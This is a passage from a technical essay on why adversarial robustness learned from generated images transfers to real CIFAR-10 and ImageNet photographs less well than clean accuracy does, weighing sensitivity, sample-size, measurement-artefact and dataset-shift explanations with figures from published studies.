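A small shift of images towards the decision boundary lowers robust accuracy more than clean accuracy only if more correctly classified images lie just over ε from the boundary than lie right next to it, which is often not the case.

A larger budget can reverse the asymmetry. In the example, the loss of robust accuracy peaks at 19.7 points when ε is 1.75. When ε is 3.5, robust accuracy falls from 6.7% to 2.3%, the same 4.4-point drop as clean accuracy. At still larger budgets, clean accuracy falls more because there is almost no robust accuracy left to lose. Ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 also have almost no robust accuracy at larger budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports that a small one had an error of 60% under attack at 1/255 and 100% at 8/255.

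The direction of the shift also matters. If the centres move 0.5 away from the boundary, clean accuracy rises by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 9.2. So photographs easier than the generated images would make robustness appear to transfer better than clean accuracy. If both centres move 0.5 to the right, one class gets harder and the other easier, and clean accuracy falls by only 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 2.9.

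Some shifts replace images with different ones rather than changing them slightly. Suppose 5% of photographs show something the generator never produces, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. If it has 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy on the rest, it loses 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 3 points of robust accuracy. This kind of shift always lowers clean accuracy by at least as many points as robust accuracy, so the view can't explain why robust accuracy falls more if the generator's main fault is leaving things out.

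Changing the mix of training data can move clean and robust accuracy in opposite directions. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a model with Gaussian classes in which some examples are hard, meaning their class signal is weaker than the attack budget. In this model, training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy.

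Whether real networks meet the condition is an open question. Risse and colleagues plotted error against attack budget for several published networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curve bends near the budget used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary to just beyond that budget, where a small shift reduces robust accuracy most. On CIFAR-10, however, the four robustly trained networks lost accuracy more slowly at larger budgets. The one with standard adversarial training had 62% accuracy at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255, so it lost an average of 10 points per step of 1/255 over the first interval and 6 over the second.

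That is weak evidence against the view, because these networks have only two convolutional layers and one of them was trained with a budget of just 2/255. Current networks keep around 70% accuracy at 8/255, so their curves may well have a different shape. This would be easy to check by attacking held-out generated images at 1/255 and at 9/255. If the view is right, accuracy should fall more from 8/255 to 9/255 than from zero to 1/255.

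A classifier of photographs need not show the asymmetry. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared every CIFAR-10 training image with its nearest neighbour from another class. Even the closest pair differed by 0.212, or about 54/255, in some colour value. They proved that when classes are separated like this, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to half that distance, here about 27/255. A small shift would not reduce such a classifier's robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to current training methods, and found that adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved robust accuracy on test images.

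### Why the inequality gives no useful bound for images

The inequality is informative only for pairs of images that are close in every colour value, and generated and real images are not that close. Ding and colleagues note that the largest difference in any pixel value between two images is nearly always close to 1, where 1 is the full range from black to white. When d is close to 1, the inequality uses robust accuracy against an attacker who can turn almost any image into any other. That accuracy is zero, so the inequality shows only that accuracy on photographs is at least 0%.

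A generator could produce much closer pairs by copying photographs, but good ones rarely do. For *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a leading diffusion model, EDM, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and checked 10,000 of the images it generated. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest, and found no copies. When they cut the training set to 1,000 photographs and trained for ten times as long, more than 90% of the images were copies. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns training photographs and a different measure of distance. However, even if a generator did copy training photographs, the copies wouldn't necessarily be close to test photographs.

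The inequality therefore illustrates a mechanism but gives no usable number. The mechanism can still operate, because it depends on each image's distance from the decision boundary, and two very different pictures of cats can be equally far from it. However, this leaves the main fact unexplained, because the view doesn't identify what puts photographs closer to the boundary than generated images. It explains how a modest difference becomes a larger loss of robust accuracy, and one of the other explanations has to account for the difference itself.

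Robustness to small pixel changes also doesn't protect clean accuracy against every kind of shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) considers training data with a misleading pattern, such as a background that usually goes with one class. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can make networks perform worse when that pattern disappears. The new analysis finds that adversarial training can also help, depending on how strong the pattern is and how easily the features separate the classes.

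### How many examples robust learning needs

A toy problem from Schmidt and colleagues suggests one reason photographs might end up with less margin than generated images. Its two classes are round clouds of points centred at θ and −θ. Each of the d coordinates of θ is about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate can grow in proportion to the fourth root of d. For 3,072 dimensions the fourth root is about 7.4, so a single coordinate may carry very little information about the class. Thousands of coordinates combined are enough to identify the class clearly, which is why one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

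For robust accuracy, the number of examples n has to satisfy, up to constants,

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \lesssim\ n\ \lesssim\ \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

With fewer examples than the left-hand side, no method does much better than guessing. With as many as the right-hand side, averaging the examples gives 99% robust accuracy. Doubling the budget ε quadruples the right-hand side. One example is still enough if ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, which is about 0.034 in 3,072 dimensions.

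The proof of the lower limit is short:

1. From n noisy examples, a learner can form a best estimate z of the centre θ.
2. Given only those examples, new points from one class look like a cloud around z, and new points from the other look like an equally wide cloud around −z.
3. With few examples, the best estimate stays cautious, and every coordinate of z is small.
4. If every coordinate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract z from the first class and add it to the second. Both clouds then have their centre at zero.
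5. The two classes now look identical to the learner, so no classifier can beat a coin toss on average.

Their experiments support this. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

A shortage of examples doesn't by itself create a transfer gap, since it also lowers robust accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution. A shortage of real examples can create one when the training images come from a generator. The lower limit applies to every procedure that turns n real examples into a classifier, including fitting a generator to those examples, sampling a million images from it and training on them. In this model, generated samples therefore can't replace missing real ones.

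The simplest generator is a cloud centred on the average of the n real examples. A classifier can learn that centre almost perfectly from a million generated samples and be very robust on new ones. But the centre is slightly wrong in thousands of coordinates. Those errors mostly average out for clean accuracy on real points, but not under attack, because the attacker can exploit every coordinate the classifier relies on, including the ones where the estimate is mostly noise. With few real examples, clean accuracy therefore transfers and robustness doesn't. This consequence, which isn't in the 2018 paper, is probably the best argument for the view because it explains both where the shift comes from and why robustness suffers more.

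The lower limit may not apply to real images, as Schmidt and colleagues point out. The noise could be much smaller than in their model, or the learner could have prior information about what real classes look like. A network trained only on DDPM images was 4 points more robust on photographs than networks trained on the photographs themselves, so adversarial training on photographs evidently doesn't use all the information in them.

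They also observe that the lower limit holds for a different adversary, who shifts the class centres by up to ε in each coordinate but doesn't alter individual images. Clean accuracy after such a shift is as hard to achieve as robust accuracy without one. The asymmetry therefore depends on the generator's errors not being the worst possible ones for the classifier. That seems a safe assumption, because nobody trains generators to make such errors.

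Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, object that the 2018 result covers a very specific case with low noise, which makes it hard to compare learning with and without an attacker. They allow clouds of any shape and find that the error beyond the unavoidable minimum is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-r^2/8}\cdot\frac{d}{n}$$

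where r is the separation between the classes, relative to the noise, after the attacker has reduced it as far as possible. The formula is the same without an attacker, except that r is larger. In the one-dimensional example, r is 4 without an attack and 2 with one, which makes the first factor about 4.5 times larger. On this account, robust learning is harder because the attack makes the classes overlap more, and how much harder depends on the problem.

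Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part, where stability means that the prediction stays the same under perturbation. Only the accuracy part depends on labels. This fits the finding that generated images with many wrong labels still improve robustness. It also suggests that the images matter more than their labels, since a network that learns to be stable around generated images won't necessarily be stable around photographs.

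### Changes to the data that barely affect clean accuracy

Two classification problems can be equally easy without an attacker but differ greatly in difficulty with one. In an example from Dan and colleagues, an attacker can change each of d coordinates by up to 6/√d. In one problem, the class signal is spread evenly, with 6/√d in every coordinate. In the other, a single coordinate carries a signal of 6. Without an attack, the best classifier makes almost no errors on either problem. The attacker can erase the spread-out signal entirely, so that no classifier does better than guessing, but can only slightly reduce the concentrated signal.

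Ding and colleagues point out more generally that any one-to-one rearrangement of the images leaves the best possible clean accuracy unchanged, because a classifier can undo the rearrangement first. The rearrangement can still lower robust accuracy by bringing images of different classes closer together. For example, suppose images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values and the label depends on whether the first value exceeds one half. The clean error is zero, and the robust error at a budget of 8/255 is about 6%. If the images are rearranged so that the label depends on the sum of all 3,072 values, the clean error is still zero, but by their formula the robust error is at least 92%.

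They then tested real datasets. To make MNIST digits less starkly black and white, they blurred each one and kept the lighter of the blurred and original values at every pixel. For CIFAR-10 they did the reverse and pushed colour values towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat x=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}+\tfrac12$$

At p = 2 the image doesn't change. At p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91, and at infinite p every value is 0 or 1. For each version of the data, they trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on the same version. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

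| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, blur width 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, blur width 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
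| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The ordinary network's clean accuracy drops by 2.1 points between the original CIFAR-10 and p = 16, while robust accuracy rises by 36.2. Across the MNIST versions, ordinary clean accuracy varies by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 15. The attacks were PGD with 10 or 40 steps, so the robust figures are probably somewhat too high, but that could hardly account for differences this large.

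However, comparing an ordinary network's clean accuracy with a different network's robust accuracy exaggerates the contrast. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also loses clean accuracy, dropping 5.5 points between the original and p = 16. From p = 2 down to p = 1, the asymmetry nearly disappears, as the network loses 7.9 points of clean accuracy and 10.2 points of robust accuracy.

Milder changes had similar effects. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure might, clean accuracy hardly changed but robust accuracy varied widely. They also reduced Fashion-MNIST pictures to their outlines, which lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3% but raised robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%.

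They could not fully explain any of this. One idea was that the attacker has less room to change pixels near 0 or 1, since values must stay between 0 and 1. But when they let the attacker exceed those limits, robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 versions changed by at most 0.3 points. Another idea was that the changes push the classes further apart. Distance between classes does correlate with robustness overall, but they built three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes and got robust accuracies of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which distances between images determine robustness.

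Each of these networks was trained and tested on the same version of the data, so the results show how sensitive robustness is to the data, not how well it transfers. Zhang and colleagues did test transfer with their rescaled digits, by moving a fixed network from one version to another. For generated images, the results imply that two sets can look alike and support similar clean accuracy, yet differ greatly in how much robustness a network can reach on each. This may partly explain the very high robust accuracy on BigGAN images.

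## The view that the gap is largely an effect of measurement

A transfer gap is the difference between scores on two test sets, so it measures lost robustness only if they are equally hard. Generated test images can be easier than photographs, and their labels come from a different source. Some photographs also no longer show their labeled class after an attacker alters them. Even if the tests are matched, a loss of ten percentage points from 95% accuracy isn't equivalent to the same loss from 60%.

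### Filtered test images

Gowal and colleagues built their DDPM set of generated images by sampling until they had 100,000 images per class. For BigGAN and VDVAE, they instead sampled 5 million images from each model, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class. This removed four in five images, mostly those that were hardest for the classifier to label. They describe only one BigGAN set, so the held-out test images presumably went through the same filter.

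Such a filter could substantially raise measured robustness. Suppose a network is robust on 60% of unfiltered images. Its robustness on the top-scoring fifth would be 100% if the filter's scores tracked robustness perfectly, and still 60% if they were unrelated to it. The actual figure is probably somewhere in between.

The filter seems to have affected the two generators differently. VDVAE's FID improved from 36.88 to 26.44, as one would expect if the filter removed failed images. BigGAN's FID worsened from 11.07 to 13.78, so the filter may have removed ordinary variety from images that already varied little.

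The training images were filtered too, so filtering isn't purely a measurement problem. A network that has never seen an unclear image may really be fragile on unclear photographs. Testing the same network on unfiltered BigGAN images would help separate the two effects. If it scored 70% there instead of 95%, about half of the 51.61-point gap would come from filtering the test set.

### Generated images are easier even for networks trained on photographs

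Li, Chen and Ho (2023) provide the best evidence for the measurement view in *GREAT Score*, which proposes a way to estimate robustness from generated images without running attacks. To check the method, they also ran AutoAttack on 17 published CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 StyleGAN2 images, and listed the results alongside each network's published robust accuracy on photographs. The attacker could change an image by at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values on a 0–1 scale.

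All 17 networks were more robust on the generated images, by 4.9 to 14.2 points and by 10.8 on average. Seven of them are below:

| Network | Training images | Robust, photographs | Robust, StyleGAN2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 67.68% | 81.80% | 14.1 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 74.50% | 86.40% | 11.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 78.79% | 86.20% | 7.4 |
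| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 80.53% | 85.60% | 5.1 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and DDPM images | 74.41% | 88.60% | 14.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 and DDPM images | 78.80% | 90.00% | 11.2 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and DDPM images | 80.42% | 90.60% | 10.2 |

The first two networks never trained on generated images, yet their robust accuracy is 12 to 14 points higher on generated images than on photographs. This gap can't be due to robustness lost in moving from generated images to photographs, so the StyleGAN2 images must be easier.

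The asymmetry between clean and robust accuracy seems to appear even in these two networks. Sehwag and colleagues list the ResNet-18's clean accuracy on photographs as 88.7%, so its clean gap can't exceed 11.3 points, even if it labels every unaltered StyleGAN2 image correctly. Its robust gap is 14.1 points. The WRN-70-16 has 90.9% clean accuracy on photographs, so its clean gap is at most 9.1 points, while its robust gap is 11.9. With only 500 images, each robust figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so we can't be certain that the robust gaps are larger. However, the limits on the clean gaps assume a perfect score on generated images, which is very generous.

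The table also has some evidence of a real loss. Two of the WRN-70-16 networks have almost the same robust accuracy on photographs, 80.5% and 80.4%, but the one trained on DDPM images scores 5 points higher on StyleGAN2 images than the one trained on extra photographs. The two networks near 78.8% differ by 3.8 points in the same direction. Training on generated images may therefore help more on generated images than on photographs, even when the test images come from a different generator. But compared with the networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the DDPM-trained ones show no larger difference. The estimate of the real loss is therefore about zero or about 5 points, depending on which networks are used for comparison.

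On ImageNet, generated images can be harder than real ones to classify robustly. Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on five ImageNet networks with BigGAN images. Four were less robust on the generated images, by 6 to 9 points, and the fifth was slightly more robust. In a setting like that, a transfer gap would understate the loss.

### Who decides the right label

People labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs, while an ordinary classifier labelled the DDPM images of Gowal and colleagues. That classifier mislabels 4.32% of the test photographs, so a network that copied it perfectly would score 100% on the generated images and 95.68% on the photographs. The change of labeller alone would cause this 4.3-point gap in clean accuracy. Copying the classifier may also have been fairly easy, since it and the robust network were both WRN-28-10s.

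This mismatch probably doesn't help explain the asymmetry. The disputed photographs tend to be hard ones, which the network would get wrong under attack whichever label counted as correct. Changing the labeller should therefore lower clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

A classifier's labels can also make ambiguous images look less ambiguous than they are, because it always applies the same rule to an animal halfway between a deer and a horse, and another network can learn that rule. Photographs still include such cases, and people disagree about them. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) studies CIFAR-10N, for which 747 online workers relabelled CIFAR-10's training photographs, giving each one three labels. A label picked at random from the three is wrong for 17% to 18% of the photographs. Some of the errors confuse classes that look alike, such as "horse"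 for a deer, but others may be carelessness, so the figure may overstate the ambiguity.

CIFAR-5m shows that labelling images with a classifier doesn't necessarily make a test easy. One classifier labelled both the training and test images, yet networks trained on 50,000 of the training images still got about 10% of the test images wrong. The argument from labels is stronger when the images are also filtered to remove those the labeller was unsure about.

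### Points, errors and probits

Whether robust accuracy falls more than clean accuracy can depend on the scale. Take two of the generators that Sehwag and colleagues compared, DDPM and DiffBigGAN. All the accuracies below are on real CIFAR-10 photographs, after training on generated images alone:

| Measure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Which falls more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, DDPM → DiffBigGAN | 94.8% → 86.7% | 53.1% → 32.4% | |
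| Percentage points lost | 8.1 | 20.7 | robust |
| Share of the accuracy lost | 8.5% | 39.0% | robust |
| Number of errors multiplied by | 2.56 | 1.44 | clean |
| Probit units lost | 0.51 | 0.53 | about equal |

A probit converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as large as the step from 50% to 84%. On this scale, the worse generator lowers clean and robust accuracy equally. In percentage points, it lowers robust accuracy two and a half times as much as clean accuracy. Measured by the proportional increase in errors, clean accuracy suffers more.

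The pair is an imperfect example because it compares two generators, which isn't a transfer gap, and because the clean and robust figures come from separately trained networks. But the arithmetic would be the same for a transfer gap.

Psychologists have long worried about this. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of two influences whose effects on the strength of a memory add up. Converting strength to probability of recall makes the effect of one influence appear to depend on the other. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that some rescaling can remove such a dependence if and only if the lines on the graph don't cross.

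If a single network had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy on photographs than on generated images, the choice of measurement scale could not explain the asymmetry. The WRN-28-10 figures for DDPM images appear to fit this pattern, but they come from two networks, so they don't settle whether scale explains the asymmetry.

The right scale depends on what someone wants to know. A company worried about attacks cares how many photographs an attacker can get past its classifier, and percentage points measure this. Probits are probably better for testing whether robustness is especially hard to transfer. If distances to the decision boundary follow a bell curve, a single shift towards the boundary lowers clean and robust accuracy by the same number of probits. But this is also the sensitivity view, in which one modest shift looks bigger in robust accuracy. So the two views largely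 agree on the facts and differ on whether to call the result an artefact.

### Photographs that stop showing their class

Researchers calculate robust accuracy on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with their most robust network, which had 73.71% robust accuracy and so failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the attacked versions of those photographs. The people also labelled the originals, and everyone marked each answer as low or high confidence.

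The judges' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most judges made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently added a different animal or vehicle, while the rest didn't clearly show anything.

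If people had labelled the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The paper's scaling laws level off at about the same figure. Excluding the invalid images raises the estimated human accuracy to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The study had only three participants, all members of the research team with no special training for the task. The attacks also targeted the network, so the 90.46% figure is weak evidence of how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them. Still, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar observation on CIFAR-100. Attacks within 8/255 turned a house into what most observers called a road, and a sea into a mountain. Those results are preliminary and concern one disputed defence.

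Invalid images could account for most of the DDPM gap, but only under an extreme assumption. Suppose that attacks on the DDPM-trained network of Gowal and colleagues make the same 7.27% of photographs invalid, that the network fails on all of them, and that no generated images become invalid. Its robust accuracy on valid photographs would then be 63.0% instead of 58.43%, and the robust gap would shrink from 5.74 points to about 1.2. If generated images became invalid just as often, the gap would instead grow slightly, to 6.2 points. Nobody seems to have counted invalid images in a generated test set. Filtered images probably become invalid less often, since their classes are clearer before the attack.

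The invalid share for the 2021 network may also be lower than 7.27%. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, and their own network is far more robust than the 2021 one.

### Training without any photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier on 300 million generated images and no photographs. On the real CIFAR-10 test set, it reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy, beating the previous robustness record of about 71%, which was set with real images in the training data. If robustness transferred badly from generated to real images, this classifier should have done badly under attack.

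The best run used one photograph for every seven generated images and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Without photographs in training, the model misclassified about 200 more test photographs under attack and 41 more without an attack. Leaving out photographs therefore seems to lower robust accuracy by five times as many percentage points as clean accuracy. Relative to the best run's errors, however, the increases are nearly equal, at 7.6% under attack and 6.5% without.

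Some or all of the difference between the two runs could come from the best run's larger network or its 500 million training samples, drawn repeatedly from 300 million different generated images, rather than from the photographs. The transfer gap for the run without photographs is also unknown, because there are no figures for it on held-out generated images. It could be 72% robust on photographs and 85% on generated images. Its result still rules out the idea that robustness learned from generated images mostly disappears on photographs, at least with good diffusion images.

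### What measurement doesn't explain

The confidence filter can't explain the 5.74-point gap on DDPM images, because Gowal and colleagues didn't apply it to them. The images could still be easy for some other reason, as the StyleGAN2 images were. But without an attack, networks trained on photographs made more mistakes on the DDPM images in CIFAR-5m than on real test images. If DDPM images are also harder under attack, the true loss of robustness is larger than 5.74 points.

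A ceiling on real images also can't explain why some generators are so much better than others. Sehwag and colleagues tested every network on the same 10,000 photographs, using the same human labels and attack. Training on DDPM images gave 20.7 points more robust accuracy than training on DiffBigGAN images. Invalid photographs limit both networks, and if attacks on more robust networks produce more of them, they should lower the DDPM-trained network's accuracy more and make the difference look smaller than it is. Changing the scale makes this loss comparable to the loss in clean accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

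Measurement probably explains a large part of the gap for BigGAN. But training on BigGAN images instead of real ones lowered the network's robust accuracy on photographs by 11 points, and no property of the generated test set can explain that loss.

### Controls that would decide the matter

Four checks would show how much of the gap is real:

1. Train one network on photographs and another on generated images, then test both on both kinds of image, with and without an attack. The photograph-trained network shows how much easier the generated images are. Subtracting its gaps from the other network's leaves the part that depends on the training images.
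2. Filter both test sets or neither. The classifier that picked the top fifth of BigGAN images could also pick the 2,000 clearest test photographs. If the BigGAN-trained network did nearly as well on those as on BigGAN images, its gap would be mostly about clarity.
3. Ask people who don't know which images are generated to label a sample of both kinds, before and after an attack. This would put the labels on an equal footing and give the missing count of invalid generated images.
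4. Use equally strong attacks on both sets and report accuracy at several budgets. A weaker attack on one set would distort the gap. For one DDPM-trained network of Gowal and colleagues, the first attack in AutoAttack left 63.53% robust accuracy on photographs and the second cut it to 60.73%. Stopping after the first attack on photographs alone would hide 2.8 points, about half the size of the DDPM gap.

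The first check matters most, and a basic version of it needs no new training. Gowal and colleagues published their networks and their generated images, so anyone could attack a photograph-trained network on the DDPM set. If that network were also about 6 points more robust on the generated images than on photographs, little of the DDPM gap would be left to explain.

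## Whether the same gap appears between real datasets

If robust accuracy also falls further than clean accuracy when a classifier trained on one set of photographs is tested on another, the gap isn't specific to generated images. The results on rescaled digits already suggested this, but those digits were altered copies of a single test set. Several research groups have since tested classifiers on new photographs.

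### Clean accuracy on new photographs

The simplest case is CIFAR-10.1, an attempt to recreate CIFAR-10 with different pictures. It has 2,000 photographs in the same ten classes, drawn from the same source as CIFAR-10, the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Classifiers still do worse on it than on the original test set.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted the accuracy of many networks after a shift in the data against their accuracy before it, and found that the points lie close to a straight line. After a non-linear rescaling of the accuracies, the line accounts for about 99% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1 among ordinarily trained networks. A network that does better on the old photographs will therefore almost always do better on the new ones.

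Robust accuracy may not follow the same pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* explains the pattern with a simple mathematical model in which the linear relation depends on the shift being independent of the networks tested. If an adversary who knows the networks picks the shift, the relation can be far from linear. According to the website of OODRobustBench, a test suite for robustness under shift, clean and robust accuracy usually trade off, so a linear relation for one doesn't imply a linear relation for the other.

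The line for clean accuracy also has exceptions. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. Only some pairs showed a clear line. In others, networks with almost equal accuracy before the shift differed widely after it, every network failed, or there was no pattern. They never found that higher accuracy before the shift systematically went with lower accuracy after it, but *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that this can happen.

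### Robust accuracy on the same kinds of shift

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench using three shifted datasets: CIFAR-10.1; CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes; and CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on the shifted sets, and the researchers describe robustness as "maintained" under the shifts.

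That word overstates the result. A strong correlation means that the models keep roughly the same ranking, which could happen even if every model lost 20 points. The results are also shown only in plots, which don't give exact losses.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind GREAT Score, tested 706 robust models on 23 shifts. Eight are natural shifts, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and the other 15 are types of image damage at five levels of severity. The attack had the same budget as in training, so only the images changed. To save computation, they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and usually gives robust accuracy within half a point of it. They checked this agreement only on unshifted images. If MM5 is weaker on shifted ones, the true losses in robust accuracy are larger than reported.

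Across all their CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points. In the 20 leading models for which they list both clean and robust accuracy before and after the shifts, clean accuracy fell by an average of 17.8 points and robust accuracy by 23.2. The falls in clean accuracy were similar across these models, from 16.1 to 18.9 points, while the falls in robust accuracy ranged from 18.0 to 26.3.

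The table below lists a network from their separate comparison of training data, then four of the 20. Each "after" figure is the mean of two averages, one over the natural shifts and one over the damaged images.

| Network and training images | Clean, before → after | Fall | Robust, before → after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% → 66.98% | 18.31 | 57.24% → 35.90% | 21.34 |
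| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 91.10% → 73.24% | 17.86 | 66.03% → 42.58% | 23.45 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 and generated images | 88.74% → 70.68% | 18.06 | 66.24% → 42.76% | 23.48 |
| Most robust network listed | 93.25% → 76.04% | 17.21 | 70.76% → 44.49% | 26.27 |
| Least robust network listed | 83.34% → 64.96% | 18.38 | 43.33% → 25.35% | 17.98 |

The asymmetry also appears between real datasets. The first two networks never trained on generated images, and they lost 3.0 and 5.6 points more robust accuracy than clean accuracy. All but the least robust of the 20 leading networks show the same asymmetry. So do another 19 CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained to resist perturbations limited by their overall size instead of by the largest single change. On average, these 19 lost 16.6 points of clean accuracy and 23.2 points of robust accuracy.

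However, half of each "after" figure comes from existing photographs that were altered, for example by adding fog. That is a different change from taking new photographs, so the natural shifts should be considered separately.

### Small shifts and large ones

Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy before and after a shift also lies close to a line for most shifts. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 shifts, the two lines are:

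$$C_{\text{after}} \approx 0.94\,C_{\text{before}} - 12.25 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{after}} \approx 0.71\,R_{\text{before}} - 5.23$$

Each extra percentage point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 0.94 extra points on the shifted images. For robust accuracy the gain is only 0.71 points, so the networks that are most robust on CIFAR-10 also lose the most robustness on the shifted images.

They extend the second line to 100% and conclude that even a network with perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 would reach only 66% under shift. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 43%. These limits look unreliable because the best CIFAR-10 network in the study had 71% robust accuracy, so the line has to stay straight for another 29 points. If the relation were instead linear in probits, perfect robustness before the shift would imply perfect robustness after it.

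The lines are more trustworthy within the range of existing networks. For a network with 90% clean and 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is typical of the better ones, the lines for individual shifts imply the falls in accuracy below. CIFAR-10.2 is another remake of CIFAR-10 from the same source. CINIC here means only the ImageNet photographs in CINIC-10. CIFAR10-R consists of shrunken paintings, drawings and other artistic versions of eight of the ten classes.

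| Shifted images | Clean fall, points | Robust fall, points | Clean fall, probits | Robust fall, probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian noise | 6 | 16 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, average | 12 | 19 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| CINIC | 27 | 28 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR10-R | 55 | 53 | 1.67 | 1.58 |

These figures are accurate to about a point because the published slopes are rounded. The clean-accuracy slopes for CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are rounded too coarsely to use separately, so their average comes from subtracting the other two natural sets from the line for all four.

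Under mild shifts, robust accuracy falls by many more percentage points than clean accuracy. The extra drop is about 7 points on the two remakes of CIFAR-10, almost zero on CINIC, and slightly negative on CIFAR10-R. The sensitivity view predicts this pattern, because robust accuracy can't fall much further once a severe shift has brought it close to zero, and on CIFAR10-R it drops to about 12%.

The ImageNet results look very different when measured in percentage points. Among the 20 robust ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues list, clean accuracy fell by 33.8 points on average and robust accuracy by 32.2. Only the seven most robust networks lost more robust accuracy than clean accuracy.

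The choice of test sets probably explains much of this. One of the four natural shifts is ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs picked because ordinary networks get them wrong. A network with 75% clean and 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet would have about 4% and less than 1% on ImageNet-A. Its clean accuracy would fall by about 70 points, and its robust accuracy could not fall that far because it starts at 52%. On ImageNet-V2, which is a remake of the original test set and so the closest match to CIFAR-10.1, the drops in clean and robust accuracy are too similar to tell apart using the published slopes.

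On ImageNet, networks still lose a larger share of their robust accuracy than of their clean accuracy. The most robust network keeps 58% of its clean accuracy and 39% of its robust accuracy. In probits, its two falls are nearly equal, at 0.91 for clean accuracy and 0.97 for robust accuracy. For the least robust of the 20 networks, the falls are 0.98 for clean accuracy and 0.94 for robust accuracy.

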